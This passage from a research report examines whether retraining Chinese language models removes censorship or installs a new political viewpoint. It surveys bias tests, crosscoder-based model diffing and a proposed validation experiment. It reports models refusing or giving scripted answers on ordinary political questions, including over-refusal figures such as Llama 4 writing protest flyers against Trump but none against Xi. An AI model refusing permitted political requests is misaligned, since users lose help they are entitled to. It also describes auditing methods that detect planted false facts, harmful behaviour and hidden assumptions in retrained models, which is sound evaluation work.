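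The figures for Tibet, 0.167 and 0.414, follow the same pattern as those for the Uyghurs. Who made the model mattered far more than language on both issues, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract. The abstract describes language effects as dominant on Chinese issues, "particularly those involving sovereignty and human rights", and these two issues fit that description best. With only two models from each country, the effect of origin may also reflect the practices of particular companies, and Lim and Röttger present their findings on origin as descriptive only.

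### Separating refusals from stance

A JSD over six labels mixes two changes, because each label records whether the model answered and, if it did, which stance it took. The JSD can be divided exactly into those two parts:

JSD(six labels) = JSD(refused or answered) + *a* × JSD(stances among answers)

Here *a* is the average of the two answer rates, and the last term weights each set in proportion to how many of its prompts were answered.

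For example, the bottom row shows how much each label adds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between Qwen's English and Chinese responses on Chinese issues.

| | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | Mostly con | Only con | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.3% | 6.5% | 58.4% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Chinese | 29.5% | 9.5% | 44.9% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Added to JSD (bits) | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

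For "only pro", the average share is 17.9%, so the label adds ½[0.063 log₂(0.063/0.179) + 0.295 log₂(0.295/0.179)] = 0.059 bits. The six labels total 0.101 bits.

Merging the five stances into a single label, "answered", isolates the part of the divergence due to refusals. Qwen refused 1.7% of the time in English and 5.3% in Chinese, which gives a JSD of only 0.007. The remaining 0.094, about 93% of the total, comes from differences in the stances Qwen took when it answered.

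Lim and Röttger's significance tests include refusals. Their chi-square tests compare two groups of models with five degrees of freedom, which requires all six response labels, including refusal. They don't state whether their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) figures also include refusals. On most issues this would make little difference, since refusals are rare. But on Chinese foreign surveillance, the Chinese models refused 20.75% of the time and the American ones 1.5%. That difference alone would produce a JSD of about 0.08 bits, and the reported effect of model origin is 0.155. If the reported figure is in bits and counts refusals, at least half of it comes from the difference in how often the models withheld an answer.

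For an edited model, the change in refusals could easily outweigh every other difference. In Cases A and B, the original model answered 40 of 100 questions and the edited model answered all of them. If each response is labelled critical, balanced, favourable or refused, the JSD between the two models is 0.415 bits, about four times Qwen's shift between languages. Refusals account for 0.396 bits of this and stance for only 0.019.

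These figures are the same in both cases because they depend only on the totals. The evaluator still has to repeat the calculation on the 40 questions that both models answered, where the JSD is 0 in Case A and 0.075 bits in Case B. Some of the 0.075 could be chance, since two batches of 40 answers from an unchanged model could easily differ by 0.02 bits.

The JSD also doesn't show whether the answers turned against Beijing or towards it. It would be 0.075 either way, so researchers should report the shares themselves alongside it. They could also adapt Rozado's phrase measure, which does show direction. He calculated the JSD between a model's phrases and those of Democrats, then subtracted the JSD between the model's phrases and those of Republicans. A negative result means the model is closer to the Democrats. One could do the same with the phrases of Chinese state media and those of a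 government critical of Beijing.

Lim and Röttger did not look at frames, and they acknowledge that stance labels miss differences in framing and rhetoric. They also did not test any model before and after a change. But an evaluator could easily add an original and an edited model to their design, since Lim and Röttger have published the code and prompts. The evaluator could then judge the size of the edit's effect by comparing it with the effect of switching from English to Chinese.

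### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

AI companies also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 mostly American topics. The five questions on each topic range from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, the angry liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the angry conservative one contains the claim that the country "is being invaded".

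OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing a political question without good reason. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often people agreed with these scores.

The highest average bias scores were 0.138 for the model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. When bias appeared, it was usually in the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or amplified language, and the models rarely refused. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to show good practice scored above zero.

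This test comes closest to what an evaluator of edited models needs. It scores refusals separately, it counts selective emphasis and omission as bias, and OpenAI used it to compare newer models with older ones. Those models differ by far more than a single edit, but the same prompts and scoring would work for comparing a model with its edited version.

The five separate scores are more useful than the overall score. Suppose an edit cuts a model's refusal score from 0.6 to 0 and raises its score for one-sided coverage from 0.1 to 0.4, while the other three scores stay at zero. A simple average of the five would fall from 0.14 to 0.08, and the model would look less biased. The score for one-sided coverage also doesn't measure which side the model favors. A model that replaced Beijing's account of Taiwan with Washington's might score 0.4 both before and after. The judge must also decide which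 viewpoints are legitimate, which is a large part of the dispute over Taiwan.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help but are written from opposite political viewpoints. The company ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the replies. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Two other measures are whether a reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses.

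| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The grader, Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models being tested, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The grading models may be more consistent than people, or they may share habits that people do not.

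The graders disagreed about some evasive replies, which matters when testing edited models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of replies even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. With GPT-5 as the grader, an original model that evaded questions about Taiwan might seem perfectly even-handed, and an edit that only ended the evasion might appear to add bias.

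Refusals also affect the even-handedness score, even though Anthropic counts them separately, because a model that helps one side and refuses the other treats them differently. Suppose a model will argue that Taiwan belongs to China but refuses to argue that it doesn't. If an edit lifts the refusal, the model will argue both sides and its even-handedness score should rise. The score stays low if the edited model argues only for independence, so the evaluator must record which side received the better reply to tell that model from the original.

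Paired prompts mainly measure how willing and able a model is to help each side when asked. A model could write two equally good essays about Taiwan and still explain the dispute in Beijing's or Washington's terms when a user asks a neutral question. Anthropic's prompt set includes some analytical and opinion questions, but most of it is about American politics.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* pairs each of 32 politically sensitive prompts about China with a counterpart about another country. The prompts cover eight topics at four levels of hostility. For example, the paper pairs Tiananmen with the shootings at Kent State University, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the prompt about China but not its counterpart.

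The same pairs could show whether an edited model had become harsher about China than about comparable conduct elsewhere. But the paired events aren't equivalent. Soldiers killed four students at Kent State and far more people in Beijing in 1989, so a fair model should probably be harsher about Tiananmen. The evaluator would need answers from several unrestricted models to know how large a gap to expect.

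Ordinary users can judge slant too. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how popular models discuss contentious subjects. Users may respond to framing and emphasis that a stance label doesn't capture, but their ratings don't show which features they responded to. Users can also miss a slant, as nearly half of the people who talked to a biased chatbot did in the experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues.

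### Scores for agreement with Beijing

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a measure specifically for Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese responses.

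For its later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

CAISI calls a model with a high score "highly censored", but the score as defined measures agreement with official Chinese talking points. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and so would one that answered frankly or one that recited the talking points of a government hostile to China. The score can therefore show that a model no longer repeats the official account, but not whether it has gained the opposite slant. To detect that, CAISI would need a second list, of misleading claims made against China, and a score for how often a model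 repeats them.

CAISI has published no such score for more recent Chinese models, so there is none to compare an edited version with. Neither its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports one.

Some tests built by Chinese researchers instead reward approved answers to political questions. The China Media Project (2025) describes two, C-Eval and CMMLU, as reflecting a consensus about what a model must know to discuss China's political system "correctly". DeepSeek, Alibaba and others report scores in the 80s or 90s on them. An edited model might do worse on the political questions because it had lost knowledge or because it had stopped giving the approved answer, and a reader could not tell which from the score alone.

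Quelle and colleagues measure how much more often a model complies with harmless political requests than with requests critical of China. This gap can move in either direction. It was under 10 percentage points for ten of their 19 models, 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and negative for Claude Opus 5. A large negative gap that appeared only after an edit would be a reason to look for a new slant against Beijing. But the gap measures what a model is willing to write on request, not what it volunteers.

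Besides agreement, some researchers examine how a text is written. *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang et al., 2024) separates an answer's content (what it says) from its style (how it says it). This distinction is useful for studying edits because an edit can make a model's answers angrier without changing their content, or change what they include while the tone stays calm.

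*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* included this distinction in its instructions for GPT-4o, which scored each answer from 0 to 3 on alignment with Beijing's narratives, selection of information and sources, emotional appeals, treatment of dissent, and use of slogans. Selection and the treatment of dissent are close to frame and salience, so these instructions covered more than those given to most judges.

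But the study then labelled an answer propaganda if any of the five scores was 1 or higher, so a slogan and a slanted choice of facts could get the same label. Its only other measure was hostility to the United States. An answer that used emotional appeals and selected facts against Beijing would probably pass both tests. An evaluator could report the five scores separately and, as with Nous Research's rule, widen the instructions to cover any government's propaganda.

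Another approach measures how far a model departs from other models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 with 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and found that it deviated significantly from a mostly Western set of baseline models. R1 did not deviate significantly on sensitive American topics. The paper notes that different baselines, such as Asian models, could change the result. If an edit replaced Beijing's viewpoint with the one the baseline models share, this kind of score would fall and the edit would look like a complete success.

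The paper also found no such deviation in the version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service. A model offered under the same name by two services may therefore answer differently on each, so an evaluator should run the original and edited weights on the same system.

Comparisons between a model and models built from it are rarer, and two of them give different impressions of how easily censorship can be removed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it (trained to imitate it) said there was. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Both looked only for remnants of the Chinese government's account.

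### How loaded wording moves the answers

The results of all these tests depend on the wording of the prompts. *Framing the Narrative*, the study of loaded terms mentioned earlier, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in American, British and Australian politics. Swapping terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

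Across all ten models, the terms moved stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Questions with built-in political assumptions moved it by 1.14 points, but they differed in more than vocabulary, so some of the movement may reflect agreement with the assumptions. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards the user's side.

Wording may explain part of Lim and Röttger's language effect. The effect was largest for "Chinese foreign influence campaigns", which suggests covert manipulation in English. The Chinese translation, *duiwai yingxiangli yundong*, sounds less suspicious. The effect was also large for "Xi Jinping's approach to governance", translated as *zhiguo zhi dao*, "the way of governing a state", which sounds respectful. A model that wrote more warmly in response to the Chinese phrase may have been reacting to its connotations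 as well as to the language.

An edit can change how strongly a model reacts to wording, and a test can miss this even if it gives both models identical prompts. Suppose the original model's average stance on Taiwan is 3.0 on a five-point scale, whether the question says "reunification" or "annexation". The edited model averages 3.6 with one term and 2.4 with the other. Users on opposite sides of the issue, who tend to use different terms, would now get answers that lean in opposite directions. A test that pooled the prompts would find no change, because the overall average is still 3.0.

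This might be a harmless result of lifting a restriction. A model following an official script gives everyone the same answer, and a model without one may adapt to its users as other models do. A swing of 1.2 points is larger than the average of 0.74 that *Framing the Narrative* found for loaded terms, but that study covered other subjects. A better comparison would be with unrestricted models answering the same questions about Taiwan.

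The table shows how well the main tests meet the three requirements. "Partly" means that a test was not designed to measure what an evaluator needs but captures some of it.

| Test | Scores refusals apart from stance? | Registers frames and salience? | Compares a model with its earlier self? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Not usually | No | Sometimes, as in the retraining study by Kamal and colleagues |
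| Rozado's combined index | No | Partly, through partisan phrases | Partly, by comparing base models with conversational ones |
| Lim and Röttger | Yes, as a separate label, but the summary JSD may mix them | No | No |
| OpenAI's five scores | Yes | Partly, through one-sided coverage | Partly, by comparing newer models with older ones |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Yes, though refusals also affect even-handedness | Partly, through depth and opposing views | No |
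| CAISI's alignment score | No | No | Partly, by comparing successive DeepSeek releases |
| Propaganda scores in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* | No | Partly, but only for slant towards Beijing or against the US | No |
| Users' ratings, as in Harrison | No | Partly, if readers notice them | No |

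## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

The tests discussed so far rely on a model's output, which rarely shows whether the model was taught an answer during retraining. Further evidence can come from the text used for retraining, the model's internal activity, and the raw text the model first learned from.

### Where the training answers came from

Retraining a model on written answers can teach it the framing in those answers. An edit that only weakens the model's tendency to withhold information supplies no such answers, though it can still make the model favour some of the accounts it already knows. An evaluator should find out whether the editors gave the model answers to imitate, and who or what wrote them.

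Perplexity has disclosed more about its training prompts than about the responses paired with them. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that the 40,000 prompts came from users who had given permission for training, and that the company removed any containing personal information. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity produced a factual response to each prompt, with the reasoning written out as R1 does. The Decoder reports that Perplexity described finding accurate, well-reasoned responses as one of its biggest challenges, but the company did not disclose where it found them. Staff may have written them, or another company's model may have, in which case R1 1776 could have learned that model's framing.

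The questions in the training data can also affect what a model emphasizes. People who use an American search engine probably ask about Taiwan's effect on share prices more often than people in Taipei or Beijing do. A model trained on thousands of such questions may learn to treat Taiwan as a business risk, even if every answer is balanced.

According to the model card on Microsoft's Azure service, DeepSeek's R1 generated the reasoning and final answers for both sets of queries used to train MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version of R1. Because R1 wrote this training text, MAI-DS-R1 is less likely to have learned a frame from a model made by a company other than DeepSeek. But R1 didn't answer most questions on blocked topics, so Microsoft presumably had to steer it towards usable answers or select them from many drafts. The card doesn't describe either process.

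Selection alone can change a viewpoint, even if R1 writes all the training answers. Suppose R1 drafts 100 answers on restricted subjects, of which 20 are critical of Beijing, 50 balanced and 30 favourable. An editor who suspects that the favourable drafts are censored keeps 18 critical, 30 balanced and 6 favourable answers. A third of the training answers (18 of 54) are then critical, compared with a fifth of the drafts.

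A later data summary from Microsoft (2025) confirms that the company used AI-generated data, but gives no information about who chose the answers or by what standard. It also states that text "is not part of the training data", apparently because the form lists the training examples under "other".

Training on a censored model's writing does not necessarily pass on the censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post promoting a model trained on DeepSeek's output, describes a test with 152 matched pairs of questions, including one pair about the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, famines under Mao and Stalin. Four LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, the DeepSeek model's scores for Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by about 45 points. According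 to the post's title, this censorship did not carry over to the new model. But if the training material contained few political questions, the new model had little censorship to learn.

An evaluator who has the training set can measure the viewpoint in it instead of guessing from its source. The evaluator can mix a random sample of training answers with answers from the original and edited models, and have coders apply the same codebook to all of them. Suppose 60% of the training answers about Taiwan name Beijing as the cause of the dispute, as do 55% of the edited model's answers and between 25% and 40% of the answers from each unrestricted model used for comparison. The edited model is then closer to its training material than to any unrestricted model, which is good evidence that retraining gave it a new viewpoint. If only 30% of the training answers named Beijing, they would be an unlikely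 source of the edited model's 55%.

A stronger check is to retrain the original model after replacing the training answers that blame Beijing with answers to the same questions that do not. The evaluator then codes the retrained model's answers as before. If the blame largely disappears, the replaced training answers caused it. This would be very expensive for R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but much cheaper for a model with 27 billion. Arete-27B is an obvious place to start because its training data are public and its maker openly set out to change the model's values, so the check would show which training answers changed them.

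### Features that differ between two models

*Six misconceptions about large language models* explains that a model's weights store both its knowledge and its habits of avoidance. Researchers can try to separate the two by studying the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes and see how its answers change.

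To compare two models, researchers can use a crosscoder, a program that describes both models' activations with one dictionary of features. It learns by rebuilding the activations from a few features at a time. Each feature has one pattern for model A and another for model B, and the lengths of those patterns show how far the feature belongs to A:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

Here ‖d_A‖ and ‖d_B‖ are the two lengths. An R near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to A, 0.5 means the models share it equally, and a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to B. If the lengths are 4 and 1, R is 0.8.

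An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss differences between two models because a feature that helps to rebuild both is more useful to it than one that helps with only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that those features could be used only to rebuild that model. In a simulation with known differences, this version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder but usually gave more false alarms.

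Researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta. One of the features found only in Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen wrote something like propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Narrower features concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status, and the charge that China traps poorer countries in debt.

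Nobody trained Qwen on new answers for this experiment, so it must already have learned the facts it gave. This supports the makers who say the knowledge was there all along. But the same feature affected both whether Qwen answered and how favourable its answer was to the Party, so an edit that weakened the feature would change both, as a steering vector might.

The answers uncovered by weakening the feature also have a framing, which the experiment did not measure. Claude Opus 4.1 rated answers to 30 prompts for coherence and for how closely they followed the Party's narratives. The ratings fell as the researchers weakened the feature, but like CAISI's alignment score, they could not show a slant against Beijing.

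Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. The model normally gave a balanced answer to a test question, but strengthening the feature made it assert that the United States was superior. A model can therefore be able to express a viewpoint that its usual answers do not show. To judge an edit, an evaluator would measure how active such a feature is when the original and edited models answer ordinary questions. If, on questions the original model already answered, the feature is active in 2% of the original's answers and 15% of the edited model's, the edit has probably done more than lift a restriction. A control edit on neutral material would show how much of that rise any retraining might cause. Finding no new feature would be weaker evidence that the edit only lifted a restriction, since an edit can also make a model rely more on a frame it already had.

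According to Anthropic, a single comparison can also yield thousands of features exclusive to one model, of which only a small fraction may matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find possible differences, which researchers should then test by other means. They found the broad Party-alignment feature in all five of their runs, the American feature in four, and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. They had also expected political features because of earlier research, so those were less surprising than the feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

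Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that their method can work poorly when comparing a model with a retrained version of itself, which is the comparison an evaluator of edits has to make. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted the crosscoder for this purpose by prioritising patterns that change between the two versions. They tested it on ten models with planted changes, including false facts and harmful behaviour. It reliably found features that caused the new behaviour and performed as well as the best methods that don't use a dictionary of features. A planted false fact is somewhat like an installed frame, but it is much easier to recognise because a frame can consist entirely of true statements.

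Before a model writes the next word, it gives every candidate a score. Another method, *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the two models' scores on the same text. In its simplest form, it lists the words whose scores changed most at each point in the text, then counts how often each word is listed. Retraining can leave traces in these scores even when the text is unrelated to the subject of the training.

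Comparing the two models' word scores could extend the search for unprompted mentions, because a word's score may rise long before the model writes it. Suppose both models read 1,000 passages from cookery books, and "regime" is among the ten words with the largest rises in 80 of them, compared with 2 after a control edit. The edit has evidently made the word more available to the model. A rise in "Tiananmen" would be harder to interpret, because lifting the restriction without adding a viewpoint would raise its score too. Even a rise in "regime" is only a reason to investigate further, since the model might use the word while objecting to it.

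### Viewpoints learned from raw text

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. Meta may have trained Llama in a way that encouraged American exceptionalism, or Llama may have learned it from the web. Pan and Xu similarly distinguish biases that a model inherits from society through its training data from restrictions that a government requires a company to impose. Lifting a restriction leaves in place whatever the model learned from raw text.

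Some of that text comes from governments. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train models, for documents that shared long runs of words with those articles.

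They found over 3.1 million such documents, which was 1.64% of the Chinese collection and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of this material.

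To test the effect of such text, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included little Chinese, and further pretrained separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web text. Every version then went through the same kind of English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to China's government than the base model's. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but less often.

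The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much. The researchers' printed example suggests that the change could be large. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the version trained on random web text answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news answered that China is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited China's "people's democracy". Osmonbekov reports that this last answer came after training on 64,000 scripted articles.

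None of these differences came from a restriction. If a developer had trained each version to refuse the question and someone had then perfectly undone that training, one version would have answered yes and another no. Yes is the better-supported answer, but that version also learned it from its training text. Lifting a restriction can only uncover the viewpoint a particular model has learned, which may be close to the government's.

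The same text probably affects commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot see. Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models supplied the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Osmonbekov reports that, in a separate comparison, answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than answers in English 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. An audit of 37 countries found a similar link between low press freedom and favourable answers in the local language, though Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

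An evaluator could adapt the phrase test to an edit whose training answers are secret. For example, to check whether Perplexity drew on a particular encyclopedia, the evaluator would collect distinctive phrases from its articles on censored topics and ask R1 and R1 1776 to complete them. Both models may have read the encyclopedia during base training, so the result would count as evidence only if R1 1776 completed clearly more of the phrases than R1. The test would miss answers that paraphrased their source. The evaluator would also need to compare restricted phrases with unrestricted ones, because the original R1 might decline to complete the restricted ones.

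State media can make up much more of the raw text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and found that state media accounted for as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A model asked in Uyghur about Xinjiang might therefore repeat the official account even after an edit had fully removed the restriction. The dataset also shows how governments can differ in emphasis without contradicting each other. In coverage of the war in Ukraine, for example, Russian media stress who controls territory, while Ukrainian media stress whose territory it is under international law.

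Censorship also removes text that a model could have learned from. If critics of a policy could not publish in Chinese, a model that learned about the policy from Chinese websites may never have been trained on their arguments. Lifting a restriction cannot fill the gap left by this censorship bias. Microsoft says that it retrained R1 to "fill in information gaps". That could be lifting a restriction if R1 had already learned the information and withheld it. If R1 had never learned it, Microsoft had to supply it, and any choice of what to supply could also change the model's emphasis.

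A maker who finds that an edited model still favours Beijing may see this as leftover censorship and train it away. The resulting model might well be more accurate. But if the model learned to favour Beijing from raw text, the extra training installs a new viewpoint. The maker could reasonably defend this change as a correction, but not as merely the removal of a restriction.

American models' sensitivity to Chinese politics, noted earlier, matters when an evaluator uses their answers as substitutes for the comparison answer. Osmonbekov describes a test of ten commercial models by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those involving freer countries. Llama 4 Maverick produced every protest flyer the testers requested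 against Donald Trump and none against Xi Jinping, and one response included the explanation that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so they are better substitutes, at least for requests of this kind.

### Trying the tests on edits with a known effect

An evaluator should know how often these methods are right before relying on them. One way to measure this is to make some edits that only lift a restriction and others that install a known viewpoint, then check how often each method classifies them correctly.

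Rozado's measures of political preference placed two deliberately slanted models on the expected sides. Waight and colleagues gave a Llama model a known slant and used other Chinese text as a control. Both experiments show that a test can detect an added viewpoint, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the test wrongly detects one when retraining has only removed a restriction.

Methods for comparing models can miss subtle additions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two ways of describing how a retrained model differs from its original. One uses internal features, and the other has a language model compare the two models' answers. Both methods detected that a retrained Qwen model gave harmful advice, but both missed that a version of Google's Gemma had learned to assume its user was a woman. They found instead that its answers had become shorter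 and less detailed, which was a side effect of the training. An installed frame may be more like that hidden assumption than like harmful advice, because it shapes an answer without appearing in it as an identifiable statement.

Researchers could start a full experiment with a model that freely discusses some low-profile dispute, such as how a country should share out its fishing quotas. They save a copy, record its answers to several hundred questions, and then train the model to withhold answers on the subject. The restricted model stands in for the original model in a real case, but here the researchers can get the unrestricted answers from the saved copy.

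The researchers next prepare several edited versions of the restricted model. In this example, they install the viewpoint that foreign fishing fleets cause the country's problems.

| Version | How the researchers make it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | They return to the saved copy | Lifting only |
| Own answers | They train the restricted model on the saved copy's answers | Lifting only, unless the training itself disturbs other answers |
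| New frame | They rewrite those answers to blame foreign fleets, keeping the same stance on quotas | Installation |
| New emphasis | They keep the content but move foreign fleets to the top | Installation |
| Diluted frame | They rewrite only a quarter of the answers | Installation, but harder to detect |
| Control | They train the restricted model on geometry | Neither, if it still withholds |

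Evaluators would then receive the restricted model and one edited version at a time, as they would with a real release, without knowing how the researchers made each version. Counting refusals would give the first five versions nearly the same score, and so would checking for factual errors if the rewritten answers were accurate. The spillover test might miss the new frame if the frame affected only answers about fishing. Frame coding should detect the new frame, and measures of salience should detect the new emphasis. The diluted version would show how large a change has to be for these methods to detect it.

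The researchers should train many copies of each version, because retraining the same model twice can give different results. Suppose a test flags 16 of 20 models with an installed viewpoint (80%) and 3 of 20 that only had a restriction lifted (a 15% false-alarm rate). If half of all released edits install a viewpoint, a flagged edit has about an 84% chance of being one of them. If only one in ten does, the chance is about 37%. Twenty models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since 3 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 38%.

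The same experiment could test crosscoders and word scores. It should also include a second restricted model that gives an official account of the fishing dispute instead of refusing. Ko's results for Qwen suggest that removing a scripted answer like this can look like a change of viewpoint on questions the model already seemed to answer. The researchers could use the saved copy to check whether a test gives that false result.

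A planted restriction may be easier to remove cleanly than one that a developer built up over months of post-training, so good results on fishing quotas would not guarantee good results on Taiwan. The researchers could come closer to the real case by planting a restriction on Chinese politics in a model that already discusses it freely. Neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reports trying its own test on a model with a known slant, which would take much less work. Either company could train a copy of R1 to be the partisan model imagined earlier and score it with that test.
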